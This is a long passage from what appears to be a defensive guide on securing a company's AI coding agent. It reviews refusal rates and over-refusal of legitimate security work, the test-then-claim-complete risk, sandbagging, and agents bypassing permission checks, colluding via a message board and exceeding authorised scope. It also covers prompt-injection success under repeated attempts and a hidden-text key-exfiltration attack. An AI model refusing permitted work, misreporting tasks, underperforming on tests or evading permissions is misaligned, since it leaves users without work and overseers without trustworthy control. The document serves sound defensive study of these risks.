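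The models refused important work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to read logs. Campbell and colleagues counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so the rates of outright refusal were lower. All three models date from 2024.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used the overall meaning of a request scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while one that used only alarming words and mentions of authorisation scored 0.572. The models were therefore doing something subtler than matching keywords, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that they were reacting to how close a request's meaning came to harmful content. If so, defenders will keep being refused, because they have to discuss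 a weakness to repair it.

A person whose request is refused can do the job another way, but an agent may leave it undone. If 50 of the company's 1,000 daily runs were security repairs and the model refused 12.2% of them, about six repairs a day would not happen. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might also report a refused task as complete. The company should therefore treat refused tasks as unfinished and pass them to a person.

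Developers can make a model handle harmful requests more safely while also refusing fewer harmless ones, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessors. But if a model had to stop every harmful action by refusing, it would have to refuse anything doubtful, and much security work looks doubtful from its wording alone.

### Refusals that are missing or have changed

Developers sometimes leave refusals out on purpose, as Anthropic does with a "helpful-only" version of its model during training. Research prototypes may never receive a product's full refusal training. Someone may also have removed the refusals from an open-weight model before the company downloads its copy, as with the versions that David and Gervais tested.

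Refusals also vary with the set-up around a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, but Anthropic gives Fable stricter safeguards. The safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a company that writes its own prompt may not get the same result. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester and an ordinary employee could therefore get different refusals from the same model.

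Refusal rates also change between versions, and can rise or fall. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 biology research prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused, without getting better at detecting harmful requests. Yet *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than the ones they replaced. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

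*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found evidence of stability, since models from one family tend to resemble each other across generations. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, needless refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61% on a test of toxic language. A company that stays with one developer can expect some continuity. But the average can stay steady while the answers to particular requests change, and a test of toxic language is weak evidence of how an agent with shell access will behave.

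The company may not know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers update models without changing their names. It also cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can weaken a model's safety training even when all the examples are harmless. A company that fine-tuned its coding agent on its own source code could unintentionally make the agent refuse less often.

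### Rare failures at high volume

Suppose that in 0.1% of runs the coding agent does something harmful that it should have refused to do. If p is the chance of failure in one run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. The company starts 1,000 runs a day, so it would have an incident on most days.

| Failure rate per run | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs | Expected failures in 10,000 runs |
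|---|---|---|
| 8% | almost 100% | 800 |
| 1% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 10 |
| 0.08% | 55% | 8 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.1 |

AISI observed unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is roughly the 8% in the first row. Cutting that rate a hundredfold gives the 0.08% in the fourth row, which still leaves about 8 failures in the 10,000 runs the company does in ten days. AISI's agents were doing a very different job, so this only illustrates the effect of a hundredfold reduction at that volume.

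The company might want no more than a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. At 365,000 runs a year, it would need a failure rate of at most about one in 36 million runs. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, it would have to complete roughly 109 million runs without a failure. At 1,000 runs a day, this would take almost 300 years.

Rates that look negligible in a developer's report can also matter at this scale. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The company's agent takes a million actions a day, so a rate just under that limit would mean almost 100 such actions daily. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own, but bypassing a permission check can do damage either way.

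These calculations assume that runs are independent, which isn't true when an attacker can try again. Attackers choose their inputs, learn from each failure and need only one success. OpenAI therefore scores one of its tests by whether the model withstands all n attempts in a series, a much harder standard than average performance across attempts.

VentureBeat reported figures from Claude Opus 4.6's system card that show how misleading a single-attempt rate can be. When the model was operating a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, one prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts and neared 100% long before 200. Presumably the attacks succeeded quickly in some test situations and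 kept failing in others. A company can't calculate its exposure to a persistent attacker from a single-attempt rate, so it has to test with repeated attempts.

In a restricted coding environment, which is closer to the work of the company's agent, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. That is a good result, but even if the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

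Failures with a common cause break the assumption in another way. All of the company's runs use the same model, so one poisoned package, bad update or badly worded system prompt can affect them all at once. Agents can also influence each other, as they did through the message board that METR studied. An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean one bad run on a typical day, or no failures for 999 days and then a day on which all 1,000 runs fail together. In the second pattern, the chance of an incident on any given day is 0.1% instead of 63%, but the incident would be a thousand times as large. A short trial would probably miss the second pattern.

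### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

The best case for relying on a model's behaviour comes from OpenAI's work after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model working on ExploitGym tasks compromises infrastructure outside its task. It compared the lightweight system prompts it uses for research models with its production set-up (the prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products). In preliminary experiments, the production set-up could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. The test was demanding because the tasks tell the agent to attack something.

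Newer models have improved too. In a test based on the same incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A hundredfold reduction in attempts might prevent more than 99% of the harm. METR concludes that the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. If only about 12 had gone looking, they might never have found each other or put together a working attack. Fewer attempts also make it less likely that an agent will find a hidden flaw in the boundary. These are strong reasons for a company to care about refusals and restraint when it chooses and configures a model.

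OpenAI's reduction is still specific to a particular combination of model, prompt and software. OpenAI's report attributes it to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another. A company that connects the same model to its own tools with its own prompt can't assume it will get the same reduction. The evaluation also measures behaviour in the kind of situation that caused the last incident, and a new common cause could raise the rate across all runs at once. A serious incident also doesn't always need hundreds of agents, since one agent took most of the unauthorised actions that AISI recorded.

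The zero for Astra also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that the model still took actions outside its scope in a minority of cases, including simulated software supply chain attacks, even when the task explicitly stated the scope.

The company can therefore assume that refusals reduce the number of incidents. A higher refusal rate is a good reason to prefer one model or prompt over another, and the company can use the rate to estimate how many alerts its staff will have to handle, provided that it measured the rate on its own set-up. It should not use the rate to estimate how bad the worst incident could be. If a run of the coding agent can read the database password and reach an outside server, the most it can leak is the same whether the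 model refuses 90% of the time or 99.99%. To reduce that maximum loss, the company has to remove the run's access to the password or the server.

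## Choosing a capability level to design for

How much access the company has to remove depends on what the agent could do with the rest. A run that can reach the package mirror but not the internet is well contained unless the agent can break into the mirror, as OpenAI's agents could.

Tests put only a lower bound on what an agent can do, because an agent that fails may have had a bad prompt, too little compute or too few attempts, or may have refused or held back. The bound also applies only to the task tested. Practice networks are often easier to attack than real ones, so success on one is weak evidence that the agent could break into a company with alert defenders.

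### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

Better tools can erase large differences between models. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, which the coding agent's design calls the agent program, then closed the gap. The company's engineers will keep improving the coding agent's harness, and any improvement could take the agent past what anyone has tested.

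The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of testing practice by an industry body for AI developers, advises testers to find out why a model failed. Some failures come from problems that are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool, and others from problems that would stop one attacker but not a better-equipped one. A failure is evidence about the capability ceiling only if it persists after the tester has dealt with both kinds of problem.

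Most tests also stop an agent once it has used a fixed number of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from AISI, shows how much this limit can lower scores. AISI ran leading models with a range of token limits. On its own set of short cyber tasks, models solved about 8% only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

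AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

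The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when AISI allows 50 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months.

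More computing doesn't help on every task. On a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, as the coding agent can in its job. AISI has tested the link between tokens and human time only on cyber and software tasks, where individual results vary a lot.

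A tester can at least see whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, the model could have done better with a larger budget. If the score had stayed flat through a large increase in budget, it is probably close to the best the model can do with that prompt and those tools. Plotting score against budget takes more resources than measuring a single score, and even professional testers are short of resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks, and often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use.

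### Too few trials

Suppose an agent tries to break into a practice server 20 times and never succeeds. If its true chance of success in each independent trial is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials the bound is 13.9%, so an agent that succeeds about one time in seven could plausibly fail all 20. For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

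| Trials without a success | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 trials of the test 36% of the time. If 1% of the company's 1,000 daily runs attempted the same task, the agent would succeed about once every two days.

The bound also holds only for the conditions of the test. If a task takes 30 million tokens and the tester allows 2.5 million, the agent will fail however often the tester repeats the trial. A thousand failures would bring the bound down to 0.3%, yet the agent might still succeed most of the time with a larger token budget. Spending some of the money on varying the prompt, tools and token budget is usually better than spending it all on repeating one set-up.

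### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran's proof does not show how often this happens. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in tests and notice when someone is evaluating them. A model has to recognise a test to hold back only during that test, so noticing evaluations makes sandbagging more feasible, but it does not show that models do it. Cheating, by contrast, can make a model look more capable than it is.

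Testers can look for signs of sandbagging, such as a new model that falls well below the trend of its predecessors, or one that solves hard problems and fails easy ones of the same kind. But ordinary models are uneven too. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, and most of those drops were probably not sandbagging.

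A stronger method is to train the model further on similar tasks and reward it for succeeding. If the model has the skill but is holding back, a little training may be enough to make it use that skill. This fails if the model holds back only on a few important tasks that the training doesn't include, or if it avoids ever trying its best approach, so that approach is never rewarded. Training on human demonstrations may also teach the model to copy a human method that is worse than its own.

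Refusal training also lowers scores, without any intent to deceive the tester. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill, because people with few resources can often get around a normal model's refusals. A company that rents its model usually can't create or train such a version, but it can ask the developer whether the published scores come from one. If they don't, or if the developer won't answer, the company can allow a larger margin.

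### Later training and pooled work

A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control network. AISI cautioned at the time that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. A newer checkpoint (a version saved at a later stage of training) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A design that had assumed in April that the model could not attack industrial networks would have needed to be revised.

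The company could cause a similar change itself by fine-tuning the coding agent on the company's source code. The agent would learn how the company's systems fit together, which would make it better at maintaining them and probably at attacking them. Even if nobody changes the model, people find better prompts and build better tools after its release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests allowing a margin above the test result, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

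Most tests also involve only one agent at a time. The Forum points out that someone could combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out to get past an obstacle that stops either one alone. OpenAI's agents benefited similarly from their message board.

Running more agents raises the chance that at least one succeeds, even if they don't communicate. If each of the company's 70 or so simultaneous runs independently tried to break into the package mirror with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97%. If the agents can leave each other notes, each can also build on the others' partial results. The coding agent's runs share a repository and a package mirror, where they could leave such notes, so unless the company separates the runs, it should treat them as a team of about 70.

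### From a weak network to a hardened one in eight months

AISI's network tests show how quickly an assumption about model capability can go out of date. The main test in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

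Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

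AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI had planted weak paths for the models to find in earlier networks, but it planted none in this one. It told the models only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

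AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The formula for failures also applies to successes, so 12 out of 12 implies a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

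*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before they could reach protected internal services, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them skip that step.

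The lack of defenders seems the most important of these differences. The median run lasted most of a day, long enough for a competent security team to notice something. The router mistake matters too, because it removed a stage of the attack, and nobody knows how many runs would have failed there. Other differences could have made the attack easier or harder than it would be at a real company. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most companies now use for logins and security, but it had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems. AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the results.

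Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an earlier outside test in which the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. Yet the same model took over Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs. Both results can be right because the two tests used different targets, so "cannot beat hardened targets" is too vague to use as a design assumption.

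Mythos Preview and the Astra models come from different developers, so these results describe the pace of the leading models as a group. Choosing a less advanced model with downloadable weights is a poor way to avoid the problem if a company expects to run its system for years, because such models are only months behind the leaders. In 2025, they were 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal cyber tests, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. AISI does not know whether these models will repeat the leaders' latest jumps.

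### Setting and recording the assumed level

The company should start by recording what tests have shown and under what conditions. The record should include the exact model version, the prompt and tools, the token budget, the number of trials and successes, whether the score was still rising, and whether refusals and filters were on. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is a good example. It reports a score of 19 out of 197 challenges on real systems and explains that the test left out the released product's safeguards, so it does not measure how easily people could misuse that product.

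The next step is to add a margin. As a rough example for cyber skills, based on AISI's figures, suppose the company starts from a published horizon of 2 hours for one of the leading models, measured with 2.5 million tokens. A budget of 50 million tokens raises this to about 14 hours. If the company accepts its provider's updates and plans to reassess in six months, a doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by 2.4, giving 34 hours. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months and reach 58 hours.

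A company that keeps the same model version can use a smaller allowance for time, but not zero, because prompts and tools can still improve. AISI's figures don't account for agents pooling work or deliberately underperforming, so the company has to add allowances for both by judgement. The 34-hour estimate is rough, but it is well above the 20 hours an expert would need for The Last Ones, whereas the measured 2 hours is well below. The company should therefore assume that the agent could take over a weakly defended internal network if it got a foothold there.

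Not every skill has a time horizon, and a model can be much better at one kind of harm than another. The company should therefore write a separate assumption for each harm, specific enough for an engineer to design against. For the coding agent, the list might look like this.

| Harm | Evidence so far | Assumed level |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking passwords or source code | Takes little skill once a route is open | Can send out anything it can read, by any open route |
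| Breaking into the package mirror | OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a similar service | Can find and use an unknown flaw in any service it can reach |
| Taking over the company network | Astra models did so on Zero Energy, with no active defenders | Can do so within a day of getting a foothold |
| Getting harmful code approved | One AISI test agent tried with false identities, and the maintainer refused | Can write a harmful change that a single reviewer will accept |

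In the last row, the assumed capability is well above what the evidence shows, because a single failed attempt is weak evidence of inability and the harm would reach every customer.

The record should also list the events that void it, including a new model version, any fine-tuning, a new tool or permission, a larger token budget, more parallel runs, and any new way for runs to share information. A published test or an incident that shows capability above the assumed level should void it too, and the record should expire on a set date if nothing voids it sooner. After any of these, the company has to approve the design again. Someone has to be responsible for noticing these events, particularly a provider's unannounced updates.

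### Measured level, margin or worst case

Designing to the measured level is the cheapest policy at first, because the company buys only the controls needed for that level. The agent also keeps most of its access. But any new result can show that the design is unsafe. A company that had relied on AISI's April finding and treated a hardened network as enough protection would have had to reconsider by December. The policy is defensible if a mistake would be small and easy to reverse, as when an agent tidies documentation in a disposable, password-free copy of the repository. It is also defensible if the company tests the agent under more generous conditions than it will ever have in use, and repeats the test before every change.

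A margin requires more controls, some of which will turn out to be unnecessary, and nobody can prove how large it should be. OpenAI used one in August 2026, while still assessing Astra. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Early tests had not shown that Astra could do this, but OpenAI said it could not rule it out, and it scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls to suit that level. In December, AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. A margin is the sensible default for most business uses, where a failure would be serious but recoverable.

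Designing for the worst case means assuming that the agent can exploit a flaw in anything it can reach and misuse everything it can read. Even then, the agent can't read a password that isn't in its environment or use a network connection that doesn't exist. The main drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. A coding agent might have to do without a live package service, and someone would have to bring in every new package by hand. Staff who find this too slow may find workarounds, which could be worse than a well-run package mirror. In return, the company needs less capability testing, and the assumption still holds when a better model comes out.

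Designing for the worst case is defensible when the harm would be irreversible or very large, or when the control is easy to implement. Keeping the database password out of the sandbox takes little effort, so the company need not estimate the agent's skill first. The company can use different policies for different harms. For attacks on its internal network, though, adding a safety margin and assuming the worst case now lead to almost the same design, because the best models have already taken over a hardened network in every completed run. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), written in response to that result, says that the progress of leading models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

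### "The model is unable, so it is safe"

Developers have often argued that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. The argument is attractive because it holds whatever the model tends to do and however often it refuses. In a common version described by the Frontier Model Forum, experts identify a skill that a harm requires, and testers show that the model doesn't have it.

A model can fail the hardest available test and still be able to do a lot of harm. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy in every attempt, so someone might have judged it unable to attack a well-secured company. But Irregular found that it could discover and exploit serious unknown flaws in several real systems, and it took two of the unauthorised actions in AISI's July tests. The experts may also have picked the wrong skill, as the Forum acknowledges, and a model that lacks it may contribute to the harm in some other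 way.

The argument still works when a model's abilities fall far short of what the harm requires. A small model that writes one-line summaries of code changes, and that fails simple security tasks even with good tools, a large budget and its refusals removed, is very unlikely to find an unknown flaw in the package mirror. The case is stronger if its scores stopped rising well before the budget ran out, and if the company keeps its own fixed copy of the weights, so that nobody can change the model unnoticed. If a model is clearly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, the company can also usually accept it on the same terms, provided it gives the model no additional access.

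None of this helps much with the coding agent. The company wants it to find and repair security flaws, and an agent that can find a flaw already has much of the ability needed to exploit it.

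## Restricting who can use the model and what it can reach

If the company assumes that its agent can misuse anything it can read and may break into any service it can reach, the company has to decide how much to let the agent read and reach, and who may give it instructions. AI developers have already made part of the second decision by choosing who can use their most capable models and with which safeguards.

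### Vetted users and staged releases

In April 2026, OpenAI began to focus less on restricting what its models can do in cybersecurity and more on verifying who can use the most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. By default, users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable, so the three levels differ more in what the model refuses than in what it can do.

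Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews in collaboration with the US government | Up to 25 |

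An individual must show government photo identification. A penetration-testing firm needs independent evidence of its work, such as an accreditation. Without that, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. For the two higher tiers, the organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and controls its outbound network traffic. Anthropic's software checks some conditions and keeps a workspace inactive until its login keys meet the rules, but Anthropic largely has to rely on the organisation's attestation for the background checks.

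Developers also release risky abilities in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by wider access for defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Anthropic staged access to its Mythos models partly by product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run Mythos 5 inside a tool that scans their code and suggests repairs, and that access through the verification programme would follow. Such a tool gives customers some of the benefit of the model's skill without letting them give it arbitrary instructions. The company can do the same internally by letting most staff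 assign the coding agent a task from a list and only a few change its prompt, tools or model version.

### What vetting can and cannot establish

Vetting can establish that an organisation exists, that it does security work and that someone is responsible for its account. It also gives the developer someone whose access it can revoke. But it can't show what an approved person will do later, or whether a particular request concerns a system that person is authorised to attack. OpenAI acknowledges that widening access will require greater confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Anyone with a stolen login also bypasses the vetting, which is a good reason for both developers' rules on phishing-resistant login.

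Outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that a small group on a private chat server gained access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

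Anthropic had approved only about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people probably had access through them. If 3,000 people have access, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it or having their login stolen, the chance of at least one leak or theft in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. For 75 people it is 7%, and for 25 it is 2.5%. Anthropic's later limits on users help, but they apply to each organisation separately, so 40 organisations with 75 users each would bring the total back to 3,000.

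Vetting people also doesn't prevent harm that starts with the model. *Path to Astra* treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm, each needing its own safeguards. In July 2026, the people running the test agents worked for OpenAI and AISI, so any vetting programme would have approved them.

Access restrictions also burden legitimate defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A small firm with skilled staff but no accreditation has more to prove than a large one. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks, but says high demand is making reviews take longer. Its target for Defense Access is two days. The shorter target seems sensible because analysing malicious software is less dangerous than writing it.

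### Separate approval for versions with fewer safeguards

A model with its safeguards reduced or removed needs its own approval, even if the company has already approved the ordinary version. OpenAI's approval of a customer for trusted access does not automatically include GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI says no contract or purchase can guarantee access to that model. Both developers also require customers to keep such access separate from anything that serves outside users.

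OpenAI has applied a similar rule to its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that all work involving Astra or cyber models must meet OpenAI's strictest security requirements, and that a significant number of workloads were still paused in August because they did not meet them. OpenAI decided workload by workload which work could resume, so each approval covered a model in a particular environment.

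About 50 of the coding agent's 1,000 daily runs are security repairs, and the ordinary model may refuse some of them. The company could follow the same pattern by applying for Defense Access, keeping it in a separate workspace and sending only the refused repairs there, rather than reducing safeguards for every run. The approval should specify the model version, the people, the purpose, the environment and an end date. Even if all 50 repairs went there, 95% of runs would still have the standard safeguards.

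### Protecting the weights

These restrictions work only while the developer controls access to the model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without vetting, filters or monitoring, and can train it to refuse less. The developer cannot withdraw the copy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger weight protection and encryption among the measures the company took when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. Encryption protects stored copies, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so OpenAI also has to restrict access to those machines.

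Copies of a model are easy to lose track of. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. OpenAI then found another checkpoint that was little used and shut it down on 29 July.

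A company that rents its model never holds the weights. One that runs an open-weight model has little reason to keep the original weights secret, but it has to stop anyone, including the agent, from altering its copy. If it fine-tunes the model on its own source code, it also has to keep the new weights secret, because the fine-tuned model may be able to reproduce parts of that code.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights belong in the trusted computing base. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, includes the weights and the system prompt, while *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out. The company should protect the weights from tampering on either view, but only the second leads to a design that stays secure if that protection fails.

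### Listing what the agent can reach

The company has far more control over which of its own systems the agent can access. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies write in their guidance that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of their hypothetical cases, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises one of the agent's minor tools and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

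The company can review its own agent's permissions in four steps.

1. List every tool, credential, data store and service that the agent can use.
2. For each one, write down the worst thing an attacker could do with it directly.
3. Remove whatever the task does not need.
4. Check what the remaining permissions allow in combination.

The list should come from inside the running environment, because design documents often omit things. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two break-in tests that IBM researchers ran on commercial agent products in 2025. One product was an assistant that finds and repairs bugs, much like the company's coding agent. Its container (an isolated software environment) could reach cloud storage holding copies of other repositories whose owners used the assistant. Its developers had assumed the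 cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted ordinary applications. The second product was a platform for building agents. Its containers held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and kept data from earlier sessions, so one user's agent might have been able to read another's files.

The second step is to write down the worst outcome the model's access allows, regardless of how the model behaves. For example, the worst outcome might be that a thief with the database password could copy and delete every customer's records.

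For the third step, the agencies recommend limiting each permission to the exact resources, operations and period that the agent needs. They give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The coding agent's permission to "read the company's repositories" could become permission to read the payments repository until the run ends. The company can sometimes substitute something harmless, such as a database of invented customers for the tests. Usage records also show which permissions are rarely needed. If only five runs in a month used a permission, the agent can request it during such runs instead of also having it in the other 30,000.

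### Permissions that add up to a harmful path

Two permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on a coding product that could read a file containing keys and could also run a basic network command without user approval. Hidden text in a code file caused the product to use both permissions to send the keys to an outside server.

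Twelve permissions make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so checking every combination by hand is impractical. Drawing the permissions as a map, with an arrow wherever the output of one can feed into another, is quicker. The company can then look for paths from secret data to any channel that sends data outside, and from any text an outsider can write to any action with lasting effects. It can block several of these paths at once by removing an arrow they share.

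The map has to include systems that react to the agent's actions. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents opened a draft change to a private repository, which started an automated build process that ran their code even though nobody ever merged the change. If the company's build system has access to a release key when it tests each proposed change, the coding agent could get the key before anyone reviews its work. Merge control would not prevent this, because it applies only when a change is about to enter the main code.

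The map also has to cover all the runs together. If one run can read secrets and another can reach the internet, there is a path from the secrets to the internet when both can write to the same folder. Some paths appear only over time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model taking steps that could each look acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A map of permissions won't predict the exact sequence of steps, but it can show which outcomes are possible.

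### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents so that systems can deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If all 70 or so of the company's simultaneous runs use one account, staff can't tell from the account name which run made a request, and they can't withdraw access from one run without stopping the rest. The company should give each run a separate identity, because different runs read different text and do different tasks.

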